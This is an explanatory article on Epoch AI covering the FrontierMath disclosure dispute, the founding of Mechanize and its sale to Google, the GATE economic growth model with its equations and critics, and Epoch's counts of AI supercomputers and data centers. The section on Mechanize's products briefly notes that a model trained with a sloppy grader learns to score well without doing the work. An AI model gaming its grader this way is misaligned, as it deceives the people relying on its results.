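# Epoch AI in 2025: the founding of Mechanize, the GATE growth model, and the tracking of AI hardware and capabilities

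## What Epoch AI is, and how three of its researchers came to found Mechanize

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organization that collects data on artificial intelligence and studies where the technology is heading. Seven people founded it in 2022, including Jaime Sevilla, who directs it, and Tamay Besiroglu. *Announcing Epoch* (2022) gave its purpose as supporting strategy on AI and improving forecasts of "transformative" AI, meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla described the purpose more broadly as improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI, so that decisions about it rest on good evidence.

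In its early work, Epoch catalogued AI models, with special attention to compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run them. By 2025 it was also tracking chips and supercomputers and testing publicly available models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. Epoch posts the results on a public dashboard and builds some benchmarks of its own.

Donors fund part of Epoch's work, and clients pay for the rest. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that finances much of the research on AI risk, has been a major donor. Clients have included Google, the British government's science and technology department and the Electric Power Research Institute. Epoch tries to charge at least what industry consultants charge, and it spends the profit on its public work.

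OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a private benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, from Epoch AI and became the only AI company with access to it. Epoch AI told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, and Sevilla later said that not telling every contributor had been a mistake. He also conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had lowered confidence in its models' scores. For future benchmarks, Epoch AI promised to tell every contributor who was funding the work, name the funders on release, keep ownership of the benchmarks and give AI companies equal access.

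### A company to automate all work

Epoch faced a second dispute on 17 April 2025, before Sevilla had put those promises into his essay. Besiroglu and two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a startup named Mechanize. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that it would produce simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy".

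The founders expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary jobs, rather than from "geniuses in a data center" making scientific discoveries, as a popular view held. They wrote that models could not yet do those jobs because they were unreliable, lost track of long contexts and went "off the rails" when a plan had many steps. They argued that better training data would fix this. Epoch's newsletter had already published the argument that broad automation would supply most of AI's value, and the founders had helped write GATE, Epoch's economic model of automation.

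They estimated the size of the market by adding up wages, which come to around $18 trillion a year for American workers and around $60 trillion for workers worldwide. These figures are generous upper limits. An employer who replaces a worker with software won't keep paying the worker's salary for it if a rival vendor charges less, so a good part of the $60 trillion would go to employers and customers as savings rather than to the company that automated the job.

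Mechanize's backers included Nat Friedman, the former head of the code-hosting site GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe; and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu at length that spring and disclosed his investment alongside the episode.

The founders left Epoch at different times. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Barnett had already gone, while Besiroglu and Erdil would stay "for another month or so". For some weeks, then, two people worked at a nonprofit that measures AI progress after announcing their own company to speed that progress. In June, Epoch AI said that Besiroglu "and three other employees" had left for Mechanize, but only three people had signed Mechanize's announcement. The likeliest explanation is that a fourth employee joined the company without being a founder,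 but Sevilla gave no name.

### What Mechanize makes

The company's main product is the reinforcement learning (RL) environment, a simulated task with an automatic grader. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and rewarding success.

Building a training environment starts with a piece of real work. For a software job, the builder sets up an isolated computer (a sandbox) with a codebase, the usual tools and an instruction, such as to add a feature or find a fault. The builder then adds a grader, a program that inspects the finished work and returns a score. An AI laboratory uses the environment in training by having a model attempt the task many times. After each batch of attempts, the training procedure adjusts the model so that the kinds of action that led to high scores become more likely. The laboratory hopes that, with enough varied tasks, the model will learn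 general habits of competent work rather than only memorize solutions. The laboratory can also use the environment as an exam by recording the score without training the model.

The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), in *Google Said to Be Poaching an AI Coding Team*, wrote that agents in Mechanize's environments develop features, deploy applications and debug code they have never seen, while the system grades their work automatically. Mechanize's customers are the companies that train the models, and it makes no coding assistant for the general public.

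GBA Eval, which Mechanize released in May 2026, gives an idea of the scale of these tasks. It is meant for testing AI agents rather than training them, but the design is the same. An agent has 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. The emulator must imitate Nintendo's old handheld console closely enough to run its games. The task suits automatic grading because one could run existing games on the emulator and compare each frame with what the real console displays.

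Most office work has no such measure of success. The founders' announcement said they wanted to simulate long tasks "that lack clear criteria for success", along with coordinating with colleagues and changing priorities after an interruption. Graders for these tasks are hard to write, and a model trained with a sloppy grader learns to score well instead of doing the work, so it is not surprising that the company began with software.

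### The critics, and what the founders and Epoch answered

The most obvious complaint was that Mechanize would put people out of work. Dyos noted that economists and policy experts had warned that startups of this type could cause mass unemployment, and Mechanize was the most sweeping of them. Besiroglu replied that wages would rise because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". He added that if wages did fall, people also have income from rents, dividends and government welfare.

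The first answer holds only if Mechanize partly succeeds, because automating *everything*, which is the company's aim, would leave no complementary roles. The second is more serious, but it depends on who owns the assets and on whether governments choose to share the proceeds. A person with no property who lives under a weak state would get neither dividends nor welfare. Some critics went further and argued that once labor is worth nothing while land and capital keep their value, whoever holds power gains more by taking what ordinary people have than by trading with them. Besiroglu does not address that argument in his published remarks.

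Others were angry because they saw the founders as disloyal. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, replied to Besiroglu's announcement, "You are a traitor." The founders have a decent defence against the charge that they betrayed an allegiance. They had been open sceptics for some time, and nobody in the dispute produced a pledge that any of the three had broken. Barnett had argued in public for years against the standard case for AI risk. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Erdil and Besiroglu rejected the whole framing of "alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and thought an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, implausible.

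Still, the critics had some grounds for making the connection. Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs among effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and counts AI risk among its main causes. Even a careful reader, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), called Epoch an "AI Safety organization" in *You Better Mechanize*. When Epoch reposted the Mechanize announcement and wished the founders luck, some took it as an endorsement.

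Mowshowitz was more interested in whether the founders were right, which he thought depended on how soon superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the most capable humans, would arrive. If it is decades away, teaching models to do routine jobs mostly yields cheaper services, and speeding that up could make sense. But if it is near, the same training data would also improve AI's general abilities at the worst time, leaving less time to prepare.

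The founders put that timeline at around 2045, mainly because of compute. The compute behind AI had grown by about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in ten years, and each major advance had needed a large increase. They thought perhaps three more orders of magnitude remained before money and hardware ran short, so major advances would come less often. Mowshowitz answered that algorithms were also improving fast, so the same compute achieved more, and that AI was already speeding up AI research. He also thought the founders were judging a fast-growing trend by how little of the economy AI had automated so far, which was reasoning that would have led people to dismiss Covid in February 2020.

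Besiroglu conceded to Patel that an intelligence explosion would be quite likely if human-level AI did arrive by 2027, because that would show such AI doesn't need enormous amounts of compute. So the two sides disagree more about whether an early breakthrough is coming than about what would follow it. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, the founders did not expect an AI that could do everything a remote worker does until between 2040 and 2045.

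The founders' position is odd, as Mowshowitz also noticed. They spent much of the interview explaining how many obstacles stand between current AI and a useful remote worker, and then predicted economic growth of 30 percent a year. The two claims are compatible if the obstacles are eventually overcome and the payoff is large enough. But the founders had also started a company to remove some of those obstacles sooner. Someone who expects long timelines and works to shorten them has to believe that a shorter one would be safe, as the founders did. Their defence therefore depends more on their scepticism about alignment than on the date of 2045.

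One reply on X that Dyos quoted directed a different accusation at Epoch itself, calling the new company "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research had been contributing directly to work on the most advanced models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks.

There is little evidence that Epoch's work fed directly into Mechanize, and no one has shown that Mechanize took private data or test problems from Epoch. But Epoch AI acknowledged in June that it had run pilot benchmarks on software engineering and remote work, which is close to what Mechanize set out to sell. It is not known whether the founders worked on those pilots. They certainly brought with them the thesis about broad automation and several years of practice in finding out what models cannot do. Any good benchmark helps a laboratory decide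 what to train next by showing precisely where its model fails, regardless of who builds the benchmark or why.

Sevilla acknowledged in his essay that many Epoch projects may help to advance AI. He wrote that Epoch will continue with projects that speed AI up or slow it down, so long as their main purpose is public understanding. Staff disagree about whether progress in AI is good for society, and Epoch is "decidedly neutral on this question" and makes no official policy recommendations. He mentioned that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. People have left Epoch both to advance AI and to work on its safety, and Epoch does not regard itself as an incubator for either.

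The essay has one sentence on Habryka's question about payment: if staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, "we might negotiate deals with them at a fair price". This commitment is weak because it leaves Epoch free to ask for nothing and doesn't specify who decides what is fair. Sevilla did not disclose whether Mechanize had made such a deal.

Some effective altruists argued that donors worried about AI risk had paid the salaries of researchers who then left to accelerate AI. A more careful version of the complaint was that in February 2023 Epoch had been raising funds to cover its work through September 2025. If its outlook changed in between, then in 2025 it was spending money that donors had given to a somewhat different organization, and it might owe them an offer to return what was left. Others pointed out that the donors had wanted forecasts and data, and had received them.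 An organization that studies a fast-moving subject will change its mind, and having to offer refunds each time would make long-term funding close to impossible.

In the days after the announcement, Epoch's director, Sevilla, wrote that he had helped to start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of the risks as the evidence came in. On balance he now favored faster development. He was not very worried about a violent takeover by AI, and more worried about concentration of power and a gradual loss of human influence. He also gave personal reasons. He wanted his family and friends to benefit, and for his older relatives it could matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in ten years or in twenty. He would not accept a hundred-year delay even if it cut the chance of a bad outcome from 15 percent to 1 percent, because nearly everyone he knew would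 be dead by then.

Some readers found this shocking in the head of a research body, since a delay that harms people alive today may protect far more people not yet born. Others replied that nobody would have objected to his concern for his family if he had drawn the opposite conclusion about AI. Sevilla stressed that these were personal views, that his staff held many others, and that he was staying at Epoch. He also observed that two of the best-known warnings of imminent powerful AI, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, rely heavily on Epoch's data, although he disagrees with both. This is probably his best argument, because it shows that people who think he is badly wrong about the future still use Epoch's data.

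The founders returned to the dispute in November 2025 with an essay titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The title's criticism is fair when applied to any forecast of catastrophe that no observation could count against. It also applies to forecasts of safety, since a prediction that superintelligence will arrive late and cause little trouble is also hard to test in advance.

### Google

None of this hurt the business. In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, so the new investors got less than 2 percent of the company. On 5 August, Business Insider reported, citing four people with knowledge of the matter, that Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, put the staff at about 35, so the deal would be worth about $43 million per employee.

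According to ifeng's account of the plan, Mechanize would remain a separate company and keep its technology, Google would get a non-exclusive license to it, and some of the staff would move to Google to evaluate and develop models. Large technology companies like this arrangement because it brings in people and know-how without the antitrust review that a full takeover invites. Google had made a similar deal with the coding startup Windsurf the year before. It also had a pressing reason to want this one, since its models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic at programming.

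The deal went through within weeks. On 25 August, Gonzales (2026), in *Google's $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight*, still described it as something Google "may be considering", but Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile lists that same month as the start of his job at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Business Insider reported on 12 September that more than ten Mechanize engineers had gone with him, according to the Chinese portal Sina (2026) in *Google Completes Talent Acquisition of the Startup Mechanize*. They work mainly on mid-training, a stage between a model's first broad training and its final tuning.

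The final price Google paid is unclear. Sina described the financial terms as public, but the only figure it printed was the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi. In the same report, Sina said the company had lost its founding team, but it did not name a new employer for Erdil or Barnett.

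## GATE: a model of how AI automation could change economic growth

On 21 March 2025, less than four weeks before the Mechanize announcement, Epoch published *GATE*, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025). It simulates a world economy in which AI gradually learns to do all paid work. "Endogenous" means that the speed of AI progress depends on how much the simulated economy invests in AI.

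All three Mechanize founders were among the nine contributors to GATE. Ege Erdil started the project, built the prototype and led much of the theoretical work. Tamay Besiroglu coordinated the project, and Matthew Barnett helped with the writing and the parameter settings. The other core contributors were Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch. Three more people built a web version in which anyone can change the assumptions and see how the curves change.

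### From investment to automation

GATE models a feedback loop between investment, AI and economic output. Investment pays for AI chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. Both increase effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. For example, if a new training method gets the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles with the same chips. With more effective compute, developers can train models that do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and can run more copies of them. Output rises, and part of the extra output funds the next round of investment.

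Better algorithms make every existing chip more useful, while better chip designs improve only the chips bought afterward. Research also has steeply diminishing returns. With GATE's default settings, doubling the yearly budget for hardware research speeds up hardware progress by only about 10 percent.

Erdil and colleagues tied automation to the logarithm of effective compute:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log S) / (log T − log S)

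Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and f₀ is the share at the start, which is 10 percent in GATE. C is the effective compute used to train the best AI model, adjusted for letting it "think" longer when it runs. S is the level of C at which the share begins to rise, and T is the level at which AI can do every task. Below S the share stays at f₀, and above T it stays at 100 percent.

The default for T is 10^36.5 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), or roughly 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of the simulation. It comes from a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain and evolution as reference points. Users can set T anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41, a range that reflects how very uncertain the value is. S is about six factors of ten below T, so each tenfold increase in C between them adds about 15 percentage points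 to the share.

GATE's default allowance for longer thinking is generous, equivalent to a 300-fold increase in training compute. C therefore has to grow only a little over 200-fold before automation picks up, which helps explain why the simulated boom starts so early.

In GATE, once AI can do a task, the compute assigned to it provides "digital workers". The number of digital workers is that compute divided by the compute needed to match one person. The hardest tasks need a billion times as much compute per worker as the easiest.

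### Why the remaining tasks hold output back

Tasks combine into a single quantity of labor through a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a standard tool in economics:

L = (∫ xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Here xᵢ is the total work that people and digital workers do on task i, and L is the combined labor. The integral adds up all tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. The parameter ρ sets how easily one task can substitute for another. It is always negative in GATE, so tasks complement each other, and more negative values make them harder to substitute. The default is −0.65.

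Labor then joins the other ingredients of production:

Y = A × L^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

Y is gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy. K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, F is anything in fixed supply, such as land, and A is the general level of technology, which stays constant. The exponents α and μ measure how strongly output responds to K and F. By default α is 0.35 and μ is zero, so F does not affect output unless the user changes μ.

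To illustrate the bottleneck, suppose that every task starts with one unit of labor, so that L is 1. AI then learns half the tasks and supplies unlimited digital workers for them, while people stay in their old jobs and capital does not change. Because ρ is negative, the tasks with unlimited labor drop out of the sum, which falls from 1 to 0.5. L rises to 0.5^(−1/0.65), or about 2.9, and output only doubles, to about 2.9^0.65. With ρ at −5, the same automation raises output by just 9 percent. If displaced workers can move to the tasks that still need people, as the default settings allow, output triples instead of doubling.

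The paper's appendix gives a similar example, with unlimited labor on a third of tasks and ρ at −0.5, in which total output grows by a factor of 2.25. By the paper's own equations, it is combined labor that grows by that factor, and output would grow by a factor of about 1.7 if capital stayed fixed.

### Who invests, and what haste costs

GATE uses a textbook growth model named after the economists Ramsey, Cass and Koopmans. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment to maximize the average household's well-being over time, with future consumption discounted at 5 percent a year. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how automation will unfold. A computer finds the plan by guessing the planner's five choices for each of 160 years, then improving the guess step by step.

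The planner cannot buy everything at once, because rapid expansion raises costs. For compute, the bill is:

Spending = V × [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (χ × a)

V is what the existing stock of compute would cost at ordinary prices, and x is the year's additions as a fraction of that stock. The default for a, which reflects how long it takes to build chip factories, is two years, and the default for χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. With these values, adding 10 percent to the stock in a year costs about a third more than the ordinary price, and doubling it costs ten times the ordinary price. The cost of adding ordinary capital rises less steeply. It is K × (x + b × x²/2), where b is one year, so doubling the stock costs one and a half times the ordinary price.

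### The default results

Even with these penalties, growth in the simulated economy speeds up almost at once, and world output rises by 23 percent in 2027. Epoch's public summary gave a rounder figure of 30 percent a year. Its launch post, also titled *GATE* (2025), gave a range of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent, or 6 to 60 percent a year.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explained that growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. They had not expected such large effects so long before full automation.

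This growth is compatible with the bottleneck. Tasks that only people can do limit the level of output, but even a doubling over three years means growth of 26 percent a year. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast automation proceeds, which depends on how much the planner invests.

The planner's best plan for 2025 invests $25 trillion in AI, about 24 percent of GWP. The paper estimates that actual spending on AI compute is around $200 billion a year, less than a hundredth as much. The plan calls for so much because employers worldwide pay workers some $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all of that work, reaching that point even a few years sooner would justify a huge investment. In March, Epoch AI had itself called a lower figure, nearly $20 trillion, unrealistic.

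### Adding brakes

Potlogea and Ho agreed that the default was far too aggressive, and thought growth of 23 percent in 2027 extremely unlikely. They tried three optional brakes:

- **Externalities.** A firm that pays for research captures only part of the benefit, so it invests less than the planner would. They cut the perceived returns to research tenfold.
- **Investor uncertainty.** The planner starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks.
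- **Labor frictions.** No worker who loses a task to AI ever moves to another one.

With all three in place, the economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peaks. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. The externality brake alone barely changes investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty lowers it from 24 to about 15 percent of gross world product, still far above anything in the real economy.

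This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because none of the brakes includes the possibility that AI fails. In the uncertainty setting, investors may doubt that AI will get past 30 percent of tasks, but the true path always leads to full automation, and they learn this as soon as AI passes that point. Potlogea and Ho showed that explosive growth occurs despite investors' doubts, but they did not test what happens if those doubts are correct.

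### What reviewers and critics said

Epoch commissioned a review from the economist Ben Golub, who was impressed and thought the paper could appear in a leading economics journal. Golub particularly praised the distinction between hardware improvements, which apply only to new chips, and software improvements, which apply to all chips. Golub's main reservation was that ρ stays fixed for the whole simulation. A fixed value cannot capture how an AI that now does routine work for an experienced professional may later supervise that professional or take over the job.

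Golub also questioned the idea that firms do too little AI research. Firms ignore both the benefits their research brings to others and the dangers it creates, such as political instability or a loss of control over weapons. Slower progress might therefore be better for society, a possibility GATE cannot represent.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin were harsher. On their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, they put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at around one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their estimate. Benzell pointed out that growth on this scale would have to reach people who mine ore by hand or clean houses. Perhaps a quarter of work can be done remotely, and AI would have to take over nearly all of it by 2027, because there isn't enough time to build robots to do the rest.

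They also disliked the single value of ρ, though for a different reason from Golub's. The model applies it to every pair of tasks, so trimming a hedge and driving a bus substitute for each other as well as any other two jobs. Benzell argued that most tasks may substitute fairly well, but the few poor substitutes hold an economy back. When the two economists chose the most pessimistic settings the web version allowed, growth still reached 10 percent in 2030. They thought a useful planning tool should at least allow for a future in which AI does not take off.

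By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had also criticized Mechanize, found very high growth plausible if AI keeps improving and people keep control of it. But he worried that Epoch had left out regulation, law and social resistance, which matter most if there is no sudden takeoff. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say a later version might include rules that could keep AI from working as a lawyer or judge.

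The most serious objection is that GATE has many tasks but only one consumer good, so it cannot represent shifts in what people buy. As manufactured goods get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on things like care and live performance, and these slow-improving industries come to dominate the economy. Economists call this the "Baumol effect", and the economist Dietrich Vollrath has argued that it would pull overall growth down toward the rate of the slowest industries. Potlogea and Ho call Baumol effects "overrated", but they have tested only bottlenecks between tasks, not this shift in spending.

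Results after full automation deserve even less trust. Erdil and colleagues note that growth often levels off in models of this type, and say that finding out whether the plateau is real would take a version that includes research outside AI. Also, when households are already extremely rich, more consumption adds so little to their well-being that good and bad plans can be hard to distinguish numerically. Erdil and colleagues built in a check for this, but Benzell still found that the growth figures became meaningless. In its guide to the web version, Epoch AI warns that some settings give unreliable results and suggests changing them slightly to see whether the answer jumps.

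### Epoch's reply, and the forecast so far

Potlogea and Ho replied that critics had faulted GATE both for overstating growth and for understating it. The model leaves out robots and the slow spread of new technology, and including them would reduce growth. It also holds general technology constant and rules out an AI that rapidly improves its own software, and relaxing those assumptions would raise growth. They added that if they kept adding bottlenecks until the numbers looked normal, they would only be forcing the result they wanted. They concluded that nobody should be nearly certain either way about whether explosive growth will happen this century.

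That conclusion is reasonable, but GATE does little to support it. Errors in opposite directions may not cancel out. The model's clearest testable result was the level of investment, which was off by a factor of more than a hundred. Potlogea and Ho admitted that they could not fully explain the gap. They took it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt the model.

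Mainstream estimates are much lower. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American GDP over ten years, or under 0.2 percentage points a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares such views with GATE's. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15 percent a year. The paper places GATE alongside the extreme scenario, although GATE's default path reaches 23 percent three years earlier. It assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. Korinek and Jones had both given Epoch feedback on GATE.

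With 2027 weeks away, the default path looks as wrong as Epoch said it would. Spending on computing infrastructure has doubled as a share of the American economy, but only to 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. Korinek and colleagues wrote in September that AI's effects on the labor market had so far been fairly muted. That does not settle whether explosive growth could come later because, as they point out, effects would be muted now both if AI's impact stays small and if a large one has barely begun.

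Epoch has not replaced the model. GATE's current documentation still describes the same three modules and constant general technology, and none of the ten newest items on Epoch's economics page, which run to October 2026, is a revised version. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch said that GATE has more than forty parameters, a "clunky" solution method and add-ons that can make it "especially unstable". Those add-ons are the brakes on which the claim of robustness depends. Epoch's more recent research has looked at other limits on growth. In a July 2026 Epoch report, the economist Phil Trammell argued that even millions of automated researchers might progress slowly, because research is hard to divide up and recombine.

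## Counting the machines: AI supercomputers and data centers

While GATE simulated what an ideal planner would spend on compute, other researchers at Epoch counted existing machines, first using public announcements and later satellite images.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the first count, appeared in April 2025, the same month as the Mechanize announcement. It covers about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. The existing sources were poor. The Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, relies on voluntary entries and tests high-precision arithmetic that AI seldom uses, and commercial analysts keep their data for subscribers.

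### How the researchers built the list

They ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing) for every 12-day window in the period, and added searches for individual countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted system names and chip counts from the results, and people then checked each candidate.

To qualify, a system had to be on one campus, contain chips suited to AI and reach at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. The performance threshold therefore rose quickly, from about 35 H100 equivalents in mid-2019 to about 2,000 in March 2025. One H100 equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that was widespread in 2024. The unit allows different chips to be added together, but it leaves out memory and networking, which also affect a cluster's usefulness.

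Many owners had published only some of the data the researchers wanted. Where performance figures were missing, the researchers multiplied the number of chips by each chip's advertised top speed. They estimated power from the draw of the chips, with allowances for other hardware and cooling. They estimated cost from chip prices, added servers and networking, and left out buildings and power plants. They think 90 percent of their cost estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth. For an estimate of $7 billion, that range runs from about $2 billion to $21 billion.

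### Growth, owners and countries

The growth rates come from 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Their performance grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, doubling every nine months, because the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6. Hardware cost and power both roughly doubled each year, growing by factors of 1.9 and 2.0.

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine with 28,000 chips and a power requirement of 13 megawatts (MW). By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis. Colossus had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power requirement of about 300 MW, as much as 250,000 American households use.

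Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The largest government machine, El Capitan, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

The United States hosted about 75 percent of the performance in the dataset and China about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one in 16-bit arithmetic. In H100 equivalents, which also count the speed newer chips gain by using shorter, 8-bit numbers, the American systems came to 850,000 and the Chinese to 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Both comparisons go by the machines' location, but customers elsewhere can rent many of them through cloud services.

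### Extending the trend to 2030

If the power and cost of Colossus doubled every year for five years, they would grow 32-fold, to 9.6 gigawatts (GW) and $224 billion. Pilz and colleagues project 9 GW, $200 billion and two million chips for June 2030. The small differences come from rounding. Cost growth of 1.9 times a year from March 2025 gives just over $200 billion, and 9 GW fits their reported 13-month doubling time for power.

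The uncertainty in the growth rate matters much more. The 90 percent interval for growth in power is 1.6 to 2.2 times a year, which over the same period gives a range of about 3.5 GW to about 19 GW.

The extrapolation assumes that the largest system stays on one site and that AI earns enough to pay for it. It also assumes that training runs keep getting longer, until the largest last 16 months in 2030. If runs stop getting longer, the machines would have to grow even faster to keep training compute on its trend. The researchers thought the industry could probably supply the chips and money, but that 9 GW in one place, the output of nine nuclear reactors, would be very hard to get. They expected companies to split training across several sites instead.

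So far the leading site is ahead of the projection. Pilz and colleagues projected 500,000 H100 equivalents for June 2026 and one million for June 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, xAI's second Memphis site had reached 1.1 million by mid-June 2026. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months. These newer trends cover only about two years and a few record holders, so the opening of one large site can shift them.

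### What the list missed

The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The missing systems could distort the trends because governments publicize their machines much more than companies do. The dataset included about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. The researchers also knew little about Google, which runs its own chips and seldom discloses their locations.

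This gap may have affected even the top of the list. The paper's leading system for June 2024 is a Meta cluster of about 25,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch later put one Google site, in Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000 as of August 2024, although a site is not necessarily one linked machine. The list is probably less complete for later years, when company systems had overtaken the government systems that dominated early on. If so, growth was faster than 2.5 times a year, and the shift to private ownership was larger than the list shows.

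The national shares are harder to judge. China's share appeared to climb to 40 percent in early 2022 and then fall, and the researchers could not tell whether that was real. They did check the country figures against other data and consider them robust. If they had been only half as likely to find Chinese systems as others, China's true share would be about 26 percent and America's about 65 percent, which would narrow the gap but leave the United States in the lead.

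Outsiders can't test this properly because Epoch AI protects its sources by removing the names and links of Chinese systems from the public file. It also rounds their figures to one significant digit, so a cluster of 14,900 chips appears as 10,000.

Epoch later renamed the dataset "GPU clusters", because many of the systems do work unrelated to AI or lack the networking for the most demanding AI training. Epoch last updated the data in March 2026 and has since marked it as deprecated. Robi Rahman, a co-author who managed the database, now works on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for warning about AI risk.

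### Measuring data centers from above

Epoch now sends users to a newer database, the Frontier Data Centers Hub, which it launched on 4 November 2025. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI promised independent checks of capacity and construction progress, whereas the older list had relied mainly on reports from owners and the press.

The search for a site often starts with a news story or a company announcement. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers scanned satellite images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They can tell an AI data center from a warehouse by the large cooling units on its roof or around its walls, its rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

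The cooling units are the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its size and its fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the next two steps:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

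IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware. Multiplying it by peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. Epoch estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity from seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit document.

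Air-quality permits for backup generators often list the number and size of the generators, and sometimes include blueprints. Where a company has disclosed its chips, Epoch calculates power from the chip count instead, which is more reliable.

Stargate Abilene in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, illustrates the full calculation. Satellite images showed land clearing in May 2024 and, later, rows of chillers with 24 fans each. The developer, Crusoe, had published figures on power and chips. Epoch collected six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

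After cooling and losses, about 103 MW per building is left for computing. Each chip uses roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so a building holds about 50,000 chips. These are newer Nvidia models, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so each building has 127,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* page lists a total of 824 MW and 1.02 million H100 equivalents for all eight buildings. At Epoch's standard price of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the site cost $31.2 billion.

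Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Abilene that would mean a range of about 590 to 1,150 MW, but this estimate is probably much better than average. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Epoch had been using about 105 MW per building.

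The opening dates are less certain than the power figures. Epoch counts the last two buildings as operational from 1 November 2026, but Oracle has given no date for them. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch assumed that Building 8 would take as long to open from that point as Building 3 had, which it put at seven months. Elsewhere on the page, however, Epoch dates Building 3's opening to late May, which would make the interval eight months and move the last opening to late November.

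### How the launch forecasts turned out

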